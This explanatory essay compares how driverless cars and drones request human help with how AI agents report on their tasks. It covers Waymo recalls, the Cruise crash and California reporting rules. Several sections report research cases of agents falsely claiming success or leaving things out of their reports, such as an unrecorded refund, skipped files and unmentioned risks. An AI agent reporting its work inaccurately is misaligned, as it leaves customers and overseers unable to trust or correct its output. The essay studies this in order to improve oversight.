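# Vehicles that request help and AI agents that report false success

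## Supervising many machines by waiting for them to report trouble

One person can supervise many machines if the machines work alone most of the time and report when something goes wrong. Driverless taxi companies already run their fleets this way, and drone regulation in the United States is moving toward it. People increasingly supervise AI agents this way too. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to carry out a task and then reports on it. How well this kind of supervision works depends on how reliable the reports are. Engineers design driverless cars to stop or ask for help when the software cannot determine what to do. AI agents sometimes stop or ask for help too, but they also report success on work that failed or that they never did.

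According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, but a car may first request that a human confirm that choice. A staff member answers, and the car continues. By contrast, an airline's AI agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database has no record of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses this case to introduce a study of agents that announce success when the task has failed.

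The car sent its request before doing anything wrong, but the agent had already failed, and the only message the customer received reported success.

### Driverless vehicles, drones and AI agents

A driverless vehicle is one whose software does all of the driving, at least under some conditions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that most of the industry uses, assigns Levels 3 to 5 to systems that perform the complete driving task. The California DMV (2026) drafted a similar definition of "autonomous mode", in which hardware and software do the driving whether or not a person is actively supervising.

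The levels differ in who responds when the software needs a human. A Level 3 vehicle can call on its driver, and SAE International has defined a "request to intervene" as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. A Level 4 taxi may have nobody at the wheel, so its requests go to staff elsewhere. An interview about the standard in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, distinguishes remote driving, in which staff steer the vehicle past an obstacle themselves, from remote assistance, in which they send instructions and the vehicle makes the maneuver on its own.

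Waymo's staff answer assistance requests, which a vehicle sends when it cannot proceed, or when its software has not settled how to, and needs a human reply. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that these workers do not continuously monitor any vehicle and that the driving software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for roughly 43 cars. When a car cannot continue, it should fall back to a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being parked at the roadside. Fortune (2025) reported that developers generally program autonomous vehicles to stop when the software is unsure.

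A disengagement is a different kind of signal. It occurs when the system or the human test driver switches off automated driving during a test. Disengagement counts are easy to misread as a record of trouble because many disengagements are routine. The California DMV complained that companies were over-reporting deactivations unrelated to safety, and argued for reports on safety-relevant takeovers and system failures instead. On April 28, 2026, the state approved a new set of rules that California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes as a comprehensive update.

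Drones are at an earlier stage. Current US rules require a pilot or a chain of observers to keep most commercial drones in sight for the whole flight, unless the operator obtains a waiver. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this prevents one launch point from serving several distant sites after a disaster, for example. A proposed rule called Part 108 would allow more flights beyond the operator's view. The regulator expects these flights to be mostly autonomous, with little or no involvement from the person supervising, according to the trade publication DroneXL (2025). The final text was still under federal review as of December 3, 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

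An AI agent has no body and usually no sensors. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, describes the basic loop. A control program gives the language model its task and the history so far. The model then either calls another tool, such as one that reads an email or makes a bank transfer, or decides that the task is complete. In this design, the same model does the work, decides when it is complete, and usually writes the report.

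### Why the supervisor mostly sees reports

A supervisor can watch one machine but not forty, and even one AI agent may be too much to watch. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than a person can meaningfully review them.

Usage data from early 2026 mostly fit this picture. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One explanation Anthropic gives is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. But experienced users also interrupted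 the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still paying some attention.

Developers often do not watch coding agents as they work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe developers who hand off a task and come back to a report, which becomes their main account of what the agent changed and established. Agents that pick up the work later may also rely on it, and an error in it can go unnoticed for a while. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) paraphrases a user who found out only later that one of 15 files had not been updated, although the agent had reported that it had.

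In management by exception, an idea much older than AI, a supervisor leaves work alone unless someone reports or notices a departure from the expected. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) reaches a similar idea from computing. It argues that because one person cannot review every decision of a fleet of agents, oversight means allocating scarce attention, and escalation to a human has to be part of the design. The paper also notes that interrupting a person takes time and attention, while failing to interrupt them risks an error nobody can undo.

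A supervisor who hears nothing from a car assumes that the car is fine. When this method works, it works because a car's silence is evidence that nothing is wrong.

### From trouble to check

Between a problem and its correction lie several steps, and each can fail separately.

1. Trouble occurs: a signal is dark, or a refund does not go through.
2. The machine detects it.
3. The machine reports it, to someone who can act.
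4. A human answers.
5. Someone, or some program, checks the outcome.

The robotaxi at the dark signal completed the first four steps. The refund case failed at step 2 or step 3, and the agent's message alone does not show which. The later steps can also fail. During a large power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests at once that some answers came late.

Steps 2 and 3 together determine how much of the trouble a supervisor ever hears about. The relation is simple:

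**share of failures flagged = chance of detection × chance of reporting once detected**

Suppose a machine detects 90% of its failures and reports half of those, so it flags 45% of its failures. A machine that detects only half of its failures but reports 90% of those also flags 45%. The two would look the same to a supervisor, but they need different repairs. Developers have to change how the first machine handles the failures it already detects. The second machine needs better sensors or better tests.

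A supervisor who reads only the flagged cases will never find the failures that the machine doesn't flag. If a machine fails 100 of 1,000 tasks and flags 45 of those failures, with no false alarms, the other 55 are mixed in with the 900 successes. About one in 17 of the unflagged tasks has therefore failed.

The formula ignores false alarms, so a machine that flagged every task would score perfectly and be useless. It also requires a count of all failures, including those the machine did not report. That count can only come from a check that does not depend on the machine's reports. The number of assistance requests a fleet sends therefore does not measure what share of its failures it flags.

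The best evidence that it is realistic to treat detection and reporting as separate steps for an AI agent comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent. They paused agents at several points during 37 programming tasks and generated thousands of questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed and what risks remained. When asked directly, the agents answered 93.6% correctly. A model that read only the agents' reports to the user answered 52.0% correctly. With the full terminal output, which was about four times as long as the reports, it answered 73.6% correctly.

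In one of these tasks, on the web framework Django, the agent identified a compatibility risk but did not convey it in its progress reports. On some sites, a user who changed their password and then visited from another device could get a server error instead of being logged out.

The 93.6% is not a detection rate. Many of the questions were about ordinary facts rather than failures, and answering a question is easier than noticing without a prompt that something matters. Xu and colleagues also kept only questions that the full record could at least partly answer. But on questions that two other models had both labeled relevant to a supervisor's decisions, there was still a gap of 36 percentage points between readers of the full record and readers of the reports.

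The database repair that Yang and colleagues describe looks like a failure of the other step. A user had reported missing tables. The agent added code to create them and said that they would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the user objected, and found that the routine was discarding every instruction because each one began with a comment. The agent seems to have missed this fault the first time, so more candid reporting would not have helped.

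### Flagged, silent and falsely successful

A flagged failure is one that the machine signals, as when a car cannot get past an obstacle and calls for help. The corresponding term for an AI agent is honest failure, which means a failed task that the agent reports as failed or hands to a human. Advani's examples include an agent that says it cannot apply an override and one that transfers the customer to a person.

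A silent failure is one the machine does not report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review every file in a collection. Some read only part of it and submitted a review that did not mention the rest. Vehicles can also fail silently. If the software misreads a scene with high confidence, the car drives on without requesting help.

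False success is a silent failure in which the agent also states that it completed the task, as with the $686 refund. This is worse for a supervisor than hearing nothing, because a supervisor who hears nothing may still doubt that the task was done. Advani points out that customers believe the problem is fixed while the order stays open or the refund never arrives.

An overclaim is a statement in an agent's final report that the record of its actions contradicts, such as a claim to have read a file it never opened. Overclaims overlap with false successes, but the test for them is different. Finding a false success requires an end-state check, which tests whether the database, file or program is in the state the task required, without relying on the agent's report. Finding an overclaim requires comparing the report with the transcript, the complete record of the agent's messages, tool calls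 and tool results.

The two tests can give different results. An agent may skip a file, claim to have read everything, and still produce a correct review, in which case it has overclaimed without failing. And if a faulty tool returns a confirmation for a payment that did not go through, an agent that repeats the confirmation has reported a false success, even though nothing in its transcript contradicts the report.

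*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can complete a task without reporting it correctly. The researchers gave models tasks in simulated houses, such as turning on a lamp, with only camera images to judge by. They scored the state of the house separately from the final report. Two models reached the required state almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but they both reached it and reported correctly in only 37.1% and 17.4%. The second model often reached the goal and carried on without reporting it. This is the opposite of a false success, but both errors come from failing to judge whether the task is done.

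None of these terms implies anything about intent. A false success is a statement that does not match the world, and it looks the same whether the agent misread a tool's output, never checked, or had the failure in its record and wrote the usual closing message anyway. Smyth and colleagues defined overclaiming so that identifying it requires no inference about intent. Chen and colleagues likewise do not infer an internal cause from a wrong report. Calling the refund message a lie would assume that the agent meant to deceive, which the database cannot show.

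The formula suggests two possible explanations for the difference between the car and the agent. Cars may be better at detecting trouble, since their sensors measure the road continuously while an agent may never look at the result of its own work. Or agents may detect plenty of trouble and leave it out of their reports. The difference could also come from the people, rules and physical consequences around the machines. A car stopped at a junction blocks traffic, so passengers, other drivers and the police will notice it whether or not it sends a request. A missing refund inconveniences nobody until the customer reads a bank statement. Which explanation is right determines whether better agents would be enough to make this kind of supervision safe, or whether someone has to build for agents the surroundings that cars already have.

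## How driverless cars and drones detect trouble and ask for help

Most public information about assistance requests comes from the companies that run the vehicles. In February and March 2026, seven of them described their systems in letters to US Senator Edward Markey, who had opened an investigation into remote assistance. The letters leave out a lot, but all seven companies describe some form of remote assistance, in which staff advise the software that drives the vehicle. In rare cases, Tesla's staff can also drive the car themselves.

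### What prompts a request

Aurora's driverless trucks request help when they meet a situation such as an unusual road closure, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). May Mobility's vehicles request it when their proposed maneuver would fall outside their pre-approved driving behavior. About 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%, which Motional attributes to better lane changing and avoidance.

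Waymo's threshold for requesting help seems to be lower. In its letter to Markey, the company said that a car may send a request in an ambiguous situation even when the software could confidently proceed. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as a check on whether the car is occupied or clean. A single Waymo request is therefore weak evidence of trouble, and a count of requests would mix real difficulties with routine checks and situations the software could have handled alone.

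Collisions and lost connections are clearer cases. Waymo's cars should alert staff to a possible collision within about 100 milliseconds, and they should pull over even if no one confirms the collision.

A vehicle can detect a broken sensor or a dropped connection fairly easily, because engineers can specify in advance how a working one behaves. The software has a much harder time detecting that it has misread a scene. For example, if it wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait, the prediction looks fine until the pedestrian steps out.

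Test records suggest that misreadings are more common than faults. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation study, reviews an earlier analysis of more than 2,500 California disengagements from 2021. That analysis traced 69% of them to the limits of sensors and software, such as missed objects or wrongly predicted paths, and only 14% to hardware, software or other faults. In the study's own analysis of the 2022 and 2023 reports, wrong predictions were the largest category of known causes, at about 24%. When the software assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction, the car gives no warning.

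### From question to answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching a construction site where cones in an unusual pattern seem to close a lane. The car asks Waymo's staff which lane is closed, and the company's system assigns the question to an available person certified for that type of request.

The person sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car detects around it, so they can compare the two. They can rewind the feeds to see how the situation arose. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, staff also see the software's planned next move.

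The assistant can answer by marking a lane as closed, asking the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, proposing a path for the car to consider. Motional's vehicles do more before a person joins in. The vehicle stops and sends a description of the situation along with its own plan, which a human agent approves or replaces. For example, the agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area.

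Narrow questions let a person help a car they were not watching a moment earlier, but the questions also focus that person's attention on what was asked. Someone asked about cones may well miss a hazard that the car has not detected.

Waymo puts the median one-way signal delay at about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 milliseconds for its overseas centers, which are in the Philippines. It told Markey that the whole exchange, including the time a person needs to look and reply, takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but did not give him a more exact figure.

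Senator Edward J. Markey's staff were more worried about the delay. Their report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, gives average one-way delays from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300 across the companies that provided figures. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second probably makes little difference to a question about cones, since the person takes far longer than that to answer. It matters more whether the scene has changed by the time the answer arrives.

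After asking for help, the car keeps driving or stays stopped on its own judgment while it waits for an answer. Waymo reports that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. But Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that a car requesting confirmation at a dark traffic signal waits for the reply. This wait is a precaution and is usually brief, but it may leave the car standing at an intersection. During the San Francisco power outage, some of these waits were long enough to add to congestion.

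When the advice arrives, the software checks it against current conditions before acting. In one Waymo video, an assistant proposes a route around an obstruction, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter the path, then continues once the road is clear. All seven companies told Markey, in some form, that their vehicles will not follow unsafe advice.

The cyclist is an easy case for this check because the car could detect the conflict itself. It is harder to see how the check works when the advice concerns something the software could not resolve. If the car cannot determine which lane the cones close, it has limited grounds for rejecting a wrong answer. Markey's office doubted the assurance because federal investigators had found that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

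After the exchange, the assistant returns to a general pool and waits for the next request, which may come from a car in another city. Waymo logs every exchange. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the program and checked whether the staff's work met the industry definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

### When no answer comes

A vehicle that asks for help needs a fallback for when nobody replies, known as the minimal risk condition. Aurora requires that its truck stay safe if no answer comes, for any reason. The truck would carry out a maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. If a Waymo car loses contact with its staff, it should keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. Motional's vehicles move to a safe position or stay in the one they have. If staff cannot resolve the problem remotely, the vehicle stays there and the company may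 send someone.

Markey's office objected that this assumes the vehicle can reach a safe stop without human guidance. The objection has some merit, because a car can only pull over if its perception is working and it has somewhere to go. On a narrow, blocked street, it may have to stop where it is. Still, a stationary car gives people more time to fix the problem than one that keeps driving in the wrong direction.

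Companies differ on what to do when a car cannot resume by itself. Waymo generally sends a person to retrieve it. Waymo has also built a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it out of a high-speed lane and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Tesla lets its staff do more. They can "nudge" a car a short distance forward or backward, reboot its systems or change its route. If everything else fails, they may take direct control and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla told Markey that this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services. The car must be stationary before direct control begins, and the system must verify the connection's quality.

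Tesla's approach may clear the road sooner, but it gives up part of the protection that the other companies emphasize, because a person who is steering depends on an up-to-date view of the road and a fast connection more than a person answering a question does.

### Why drones need a different fallback

A drone cannot simply stop, because staying in the air uses up its battery. A multirotor drone can hover for a while, but it may then lack the power to get home, and most fixed-wing drones cannot hover. Before takeoff, engineers therefore load a plan for a lost radio link or a fault in flight. Typically, the drone flies back to its launch point if it can and otherwise lands at another site or directly below, and the ground software alerts the pilot.

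That alert differs from a Waymo request because the pilot does not have to wait for the drone to detect a problem and describe it. A drone on a delivery flight normally sends its position and condition to the ground continuously, so if the link fails, the missing data trigger the alert. This works well for lost links and many hardware faults, but not for a drone that has miscalculated its own position, since that drone would keep transmitting data that look normal.

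The law also treats drones and cars differently in how many machines one person may oversee. Part 107, the current US rule for small drones, limits a pilot to one aircraft at a time unless the operator gets a waiver. No federal standard governs remote assistance for cars, so each company decides how many vehicles its staff can support.

### How often the cars need help

The best-known figures on that question are Waymo's 70 assistants on duty and 3,000 vehicles. Futurism put the ratio at roughly one assistant for every 41 vehicles and took it as support for Waymo's claim that the software does nearly all the driving.

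The ratio is only a rough guide because it compares the staff on duty at a given moment with every car in the fleet, including cars that are charging, parked or under repair. The 70 staff also include the Event Response Team, who handle collisions, talk to the police and arrange towing, so fewer than 70 people are free to answer ordinary questions. Waymo treats its actual ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential.

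Mileage gives a somewhat better estimate of the number of cars per assistant. Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average, which is roughly 340 miles for each assistant on duty. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, stops included, about 1,600 cars were on the road at an average moment, or 23 per assistant. The number of cars in service varies over the day, but the true ratio could easily be half the one Futurism calculated.

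Even the true ratio would not show how often the cars need help. If each request takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time and the 70 assistants were busy every minute of the week, they could handle about 1.4 million requests, or one for every three miles of driving. If they spent only a twentieth of their time on requests, they would handle one for every 57 miles. Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week, which works out to roughly ten miles of driving per ride, including miles without passengers. The same number of assistants could therefore mean several requests per ride or one request every five or six rides.

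In a letter dated February 3, 2026, Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox 14 questions, including how often remote sessions occur, per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them change the vehicle's driving plan. All seven companies declined to give these figures.

Their reasons varied. Waymo called the data a trade secret but said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time. May Mobility argued that companies do not measure these things in a standard way, so the numbers would not be comparable and could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey complained of "a stunning lack of transparency" and urged federal safety officials to investigate. His office also announced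 forthcoming legislation with reporting requirements.

The companies have a point that their rates of help requests are hard to compare. Waymo's cars send requests even when they could proceed without help, so Waymo might report a higher rate than a competitor whose software is worse but requests help less readily. Markey's office may be right to treat frequent help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than the companies claim, but a cautious car would also produce a high rate.

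The second half of Markey's question avoids much of this problem by asking for the share of requests in which a human's answer changed what the car did. That share would distinguish real help from second opinions. Waymo's phrase "vast majority" suggests that its share is small, but without the total number of requests, we can't tell whether that means many interventions or very few. Neither number would measure how often a car should have sent a request but didn't.

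### Who acted first in road tests

Someone has to watch the cars to find out what they miss. In California's road tests, a trained driver usually sits at the wheel, ready to take over. The California Code of Regulations required companies to state whether each disengagement was started by the automated system, the test driver or someone else, such as a remote operator. If the driver took over first, the car might have failed to detect the problem.

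By this measure the human usually acted first. Khan and colleagues counted 8,216 disengagements in the 2022 reports, of which the system started 937, or 11%. In 2023 it started 1,087 of 6,562, or 17%. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) analyzed about 39,000 disengagements, mostly from 2019 to 2022, and found that the system started 22.6%. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a sample of Waymo's disengagements from 2014 to 2016, in which the system started about half.

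Companies told their drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt, and in many cases the car might have managed without them. A driver who brakes early also prevents the car from reacting a second later. The 83% figure for 2023 therefore doesn't show that cars missed that share of the trouble they met. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) summarizes earlier research in which drivers started 80% of disengagements, either because a maneuver made them uncomfortable or because they did not trust the car enough to wait.

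How often the system acted before the driver depends on how many driver takeovers involved real trouble. As a rough calculation, if all 1,087 of the system's disengagements in 2023 and all 5,495 driver takeovers involved real trouble, the system acted first in 17% of cases. If only one in ten driver takeovers did, the system acted first in 66%. The reports do not contain enough information to choose between these figures. Only about 4% of the entries from 2022 and 2023 had a distinct description of what happened; the rest repeated stock phrases.

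According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and left out the disengagements that would have been harmless. But each company used its own definition of a reportable disengagement, so the statewide totals mix filtered and unfiltered data. The totals also depend heavily on which companies were testing, with Apple alone filing about 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023.

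Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that disengagement rates cannot rank companies by safety. The rate reflects the routes, vehicles and testing strategy a company chose as well as the quality of its software. The California DMV said it did not design the reports for comparing companies when it announced those for December 2024 to November 2025 in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The reports have also never covered commercial service, so they omit most trips taken by Waymo's paying passengers.

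### What California counts now

The rules California approved in April 2026 drop disengagement reporting, in line with the California DMV's complaint about routine deactivations. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies must instead report when a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the software from driving reliably.

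Some of the other new measures are improvements because they do not depend on the car detecting its own mistake. Companies must report hard braking during tests. In the version the department described in February, hard braking means slowing by at least 3 meters per second, at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. The police can issue notices when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies must also report when a driverless vehicle gets stuck and needs manual intervention, which is called an immobilization. This requirement extends to commercial service.

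The new definition of a failure is a more doubtful change. It clearly covers a driver taking over because a sensor fails. But if every component is working and the software misjudges a cyclist, a company might reasonably decide that it does not have to report the takeover, because the driver is responding to a mistake rather than a malfunction. In the 2021 data, limitations of this kind caused about five times as many disengagements as faults did.

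The old reports were noisy, but they included cases where a person saw a problem that the car had not signaled. If companies read the new definition narrowly, many of those cases will disappear from the public record unless they also lead to hard braking, a police notice or a crash. The department's new measures do not include assistance requests either, so companies can still keep those numbers private.

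## Where the vehicles' system of requests breaks down

For the request system to work, a driverless car must notice trouble, stop and get an answer within seconds. In several failures since 2023, one of these steps went wrong. In most of these cases, the software misjudged the situation and did not detect its mistake, so it did not request help. In San Francisco, cars sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind. In Austin, a car sent a sensible question and a person gave it the wrong answer.

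Most of the evidence on causes comes from recall reports that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Robotaxi recalls usually involve software, and the company has often updated the cars before it files. The company itself describes the defect and the remedy, so the causes in these reports are its own findings.

### School buses in Austin

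In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, which is illegal in Texas. Texas officials reported at least 19 cases after the school year began (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 Waymo vehicles. Some had stopped or were stopping for school buses, then set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo explained that it had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, but a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software in some cars wrongly identified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and they drove on to clear the way.

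These cars detected the bus but not their own error. A car that has determined it is in the way has no obvious trigger for requesting help, and the recall report does not mention any requests. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hit and that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working as the cars passed. That makes the passes less dangerous than they sound, but a remote assistant waiting for requests would still not have known about them.

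The update also made earlier experience a poor guide. Waymo stated that the behavior appeared only with the August release, although the feature for yielding to priority vehicles was older. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that if the failures were new, Waymo's earlier safe miles came from different software and did not predict how the cars would behave around buses. For a supervisor, a system's long record of being right not to ask for help may therefore stop being good evidence once the system is updated.

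Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case, on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and continued past the bus. But much of the public evidence came from cameras on the buses. Koopman notes that Austin produced most of the reports because its buses have automated enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing the car. The difference in the number of reports may therefore be due as much to the cameras as to how the cars behaved.

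Waymo installed a software correction between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall on December 10, so the recall added no new software. Austin's school district reported five more passes in November, after Waymo had begun to issue the correction. Some cars may not have received it yet, so those five passes do not prove that it failed. The incidents of January 12 and 14, 2026 are harder to explain that way, because every affected car had the new software by then.

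In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The causes of these later passes are mostly still undetermined. They may not all be software errors, because in the January 12 case a human had given the car false information.

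### Closed freeway lanes

The clearest missed detections in Waymo's filings happened in Phoenix in April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cars, one on April 11 and five on April 19, that did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. The roadworks were planned, so Waymo could in principle have learned of them without relying on the cars to read a sign.

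On May 18, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. The first fault is a bad decision by a car that detected the cones, while the second leaves the car with no decision to make because it doesn't recognize the closure. The report does not specify which explanation applies to each car.

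In June, Waymo updated its software to recognize construction zones better and give them more weight. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may already be inside one, and gave remote assistants more ways to help there. The last two changes are sensible because they help when a car still fails to notice the entrance to a zone.

Waymo's cars continued to enter closed lanes in the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but Rivers reports three more incidents on November 9. None of the incidents caused a collision or injury.

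California barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11, citing repeated entries into zones where people were working. The last three entries appear to have led to the ban. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* describes three cars that drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car had appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

Accounts differ on when the Burlingame entry happened. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives November 5, which would put it before the update. November 9 fits better with the recall chronology and KQED's report, and would mean the update had already failed to prevent a repeat.

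The cause of the November entries is still unknown. The recall filing, as quoted by Wilkins, describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This suggests a detection problem but does not show what each car at Burlingame perceived. By November 30, Waymo had no remedy except keeping its driverless cars off freeways. California wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones before it lets them back. The eleven incidents are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly over the same weeks.

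These failures cluster, which is a problem for anyone supervising a fleet. Five cars made the mistake on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars that run the same software are likely to misread the same scene in the same way. If seven of them pass a construction site without requesting help, their supervisor has little more evidence that the road is fine than if only one had. Seven human taxi drivers who passed it without calling in would give their dispatcher seven fairly independent reasons to think so.

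### Detecting a hazard and driving on

A car can also detect the hazard but fail to respond properly. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going.

The report does not mention an assistance request, and a request alone would probably not have been enough. At 40 mph a car covers nearly 300 feet in five seconds, so a human's answer is useful only if the car first stops or slows a great deal. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. As on the freeways, the company dealt with a weakness in the cars by restricting where they drive. The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction around schools at pick-up and drop-off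 times, but Waymo refused.

One of the November recalls concerns another failure after an initial detection. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car seems to have treated the instruction as over once it could no longer see the officer, whereas a human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6.

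### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

The most serious missed detection involved Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The software had detected a collision but classified it as a side impact. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise acknowledged that after some collisions its cars might try to pull over when they should stay still, for example when a pedestrian was on the ground in front of the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that one of the car's cameras had captured the woman's legs but that the software did not track her.

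After many collisions, moving out of traffic is a reasonable way to reach a minimal risk condition. Here the fallback caused further injury because it depended on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit. A rule to stop and wait after any collision would have avoided the dragging, but would also have left more cars in traffic after minor bumps.

### Tesla and poor visibility

The evidence about Tesla is less settled. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating the company's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. NHTSA wanted to know whether the software can detect when its view of the road has deteriorated and respond appropriately.

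Sun glare is harder to detect than a broken camera. A camera pointed at the sun may be working normally and still produce an image with no usable information about the road ahead. If the software can't detect a pedestrian in the glare, the result may look much like an empty road unless engineers have built a separate test of image quality.

Opening an investigation does not establish that this test failed in the four crashes. The software might have detected the glare and warned too late, or responded badly. With Tesla's system, unlike a robotaxi's, a person in the driver's seat is also supposed to watch the road throughout. That person should not need a warning, but someone used to the software driving well may wait for one.

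### Too many requests in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the area. According to Waymo's filing with California's utilities regulator, they had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours.

At about 5 p.m., requests to confirm that a car could proceed rose well above normal. Answers took longer than usual, and some cars waited for them at dark intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and worked faster to park the cars or return them to their depots. It had started calling some back around 3 p.m. because its own facilities had also lost power.

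Over those eleven hours, Waymo's cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. California counts a stop of this length when the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, at most 63 cases, people retrieved the car manually. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved.

Waymo said that dark signals did not cause all of these stops. Some may have come from heavy traffic, other people's erratic driving or an ordinary wait at a busy merge. The company also argued that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. The figure of 1,593 is therefore an upper limit on how many stops of this length the backlog of requests could have caused.

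The 96% figure describes only how the stops ended, so a car that moved after three minutes counts the same as one that moved after thirty. The regulator had asked how long the stops lasted before someone took corrective action, but Waymo's answer gives no durations. It also omits the number of requests.

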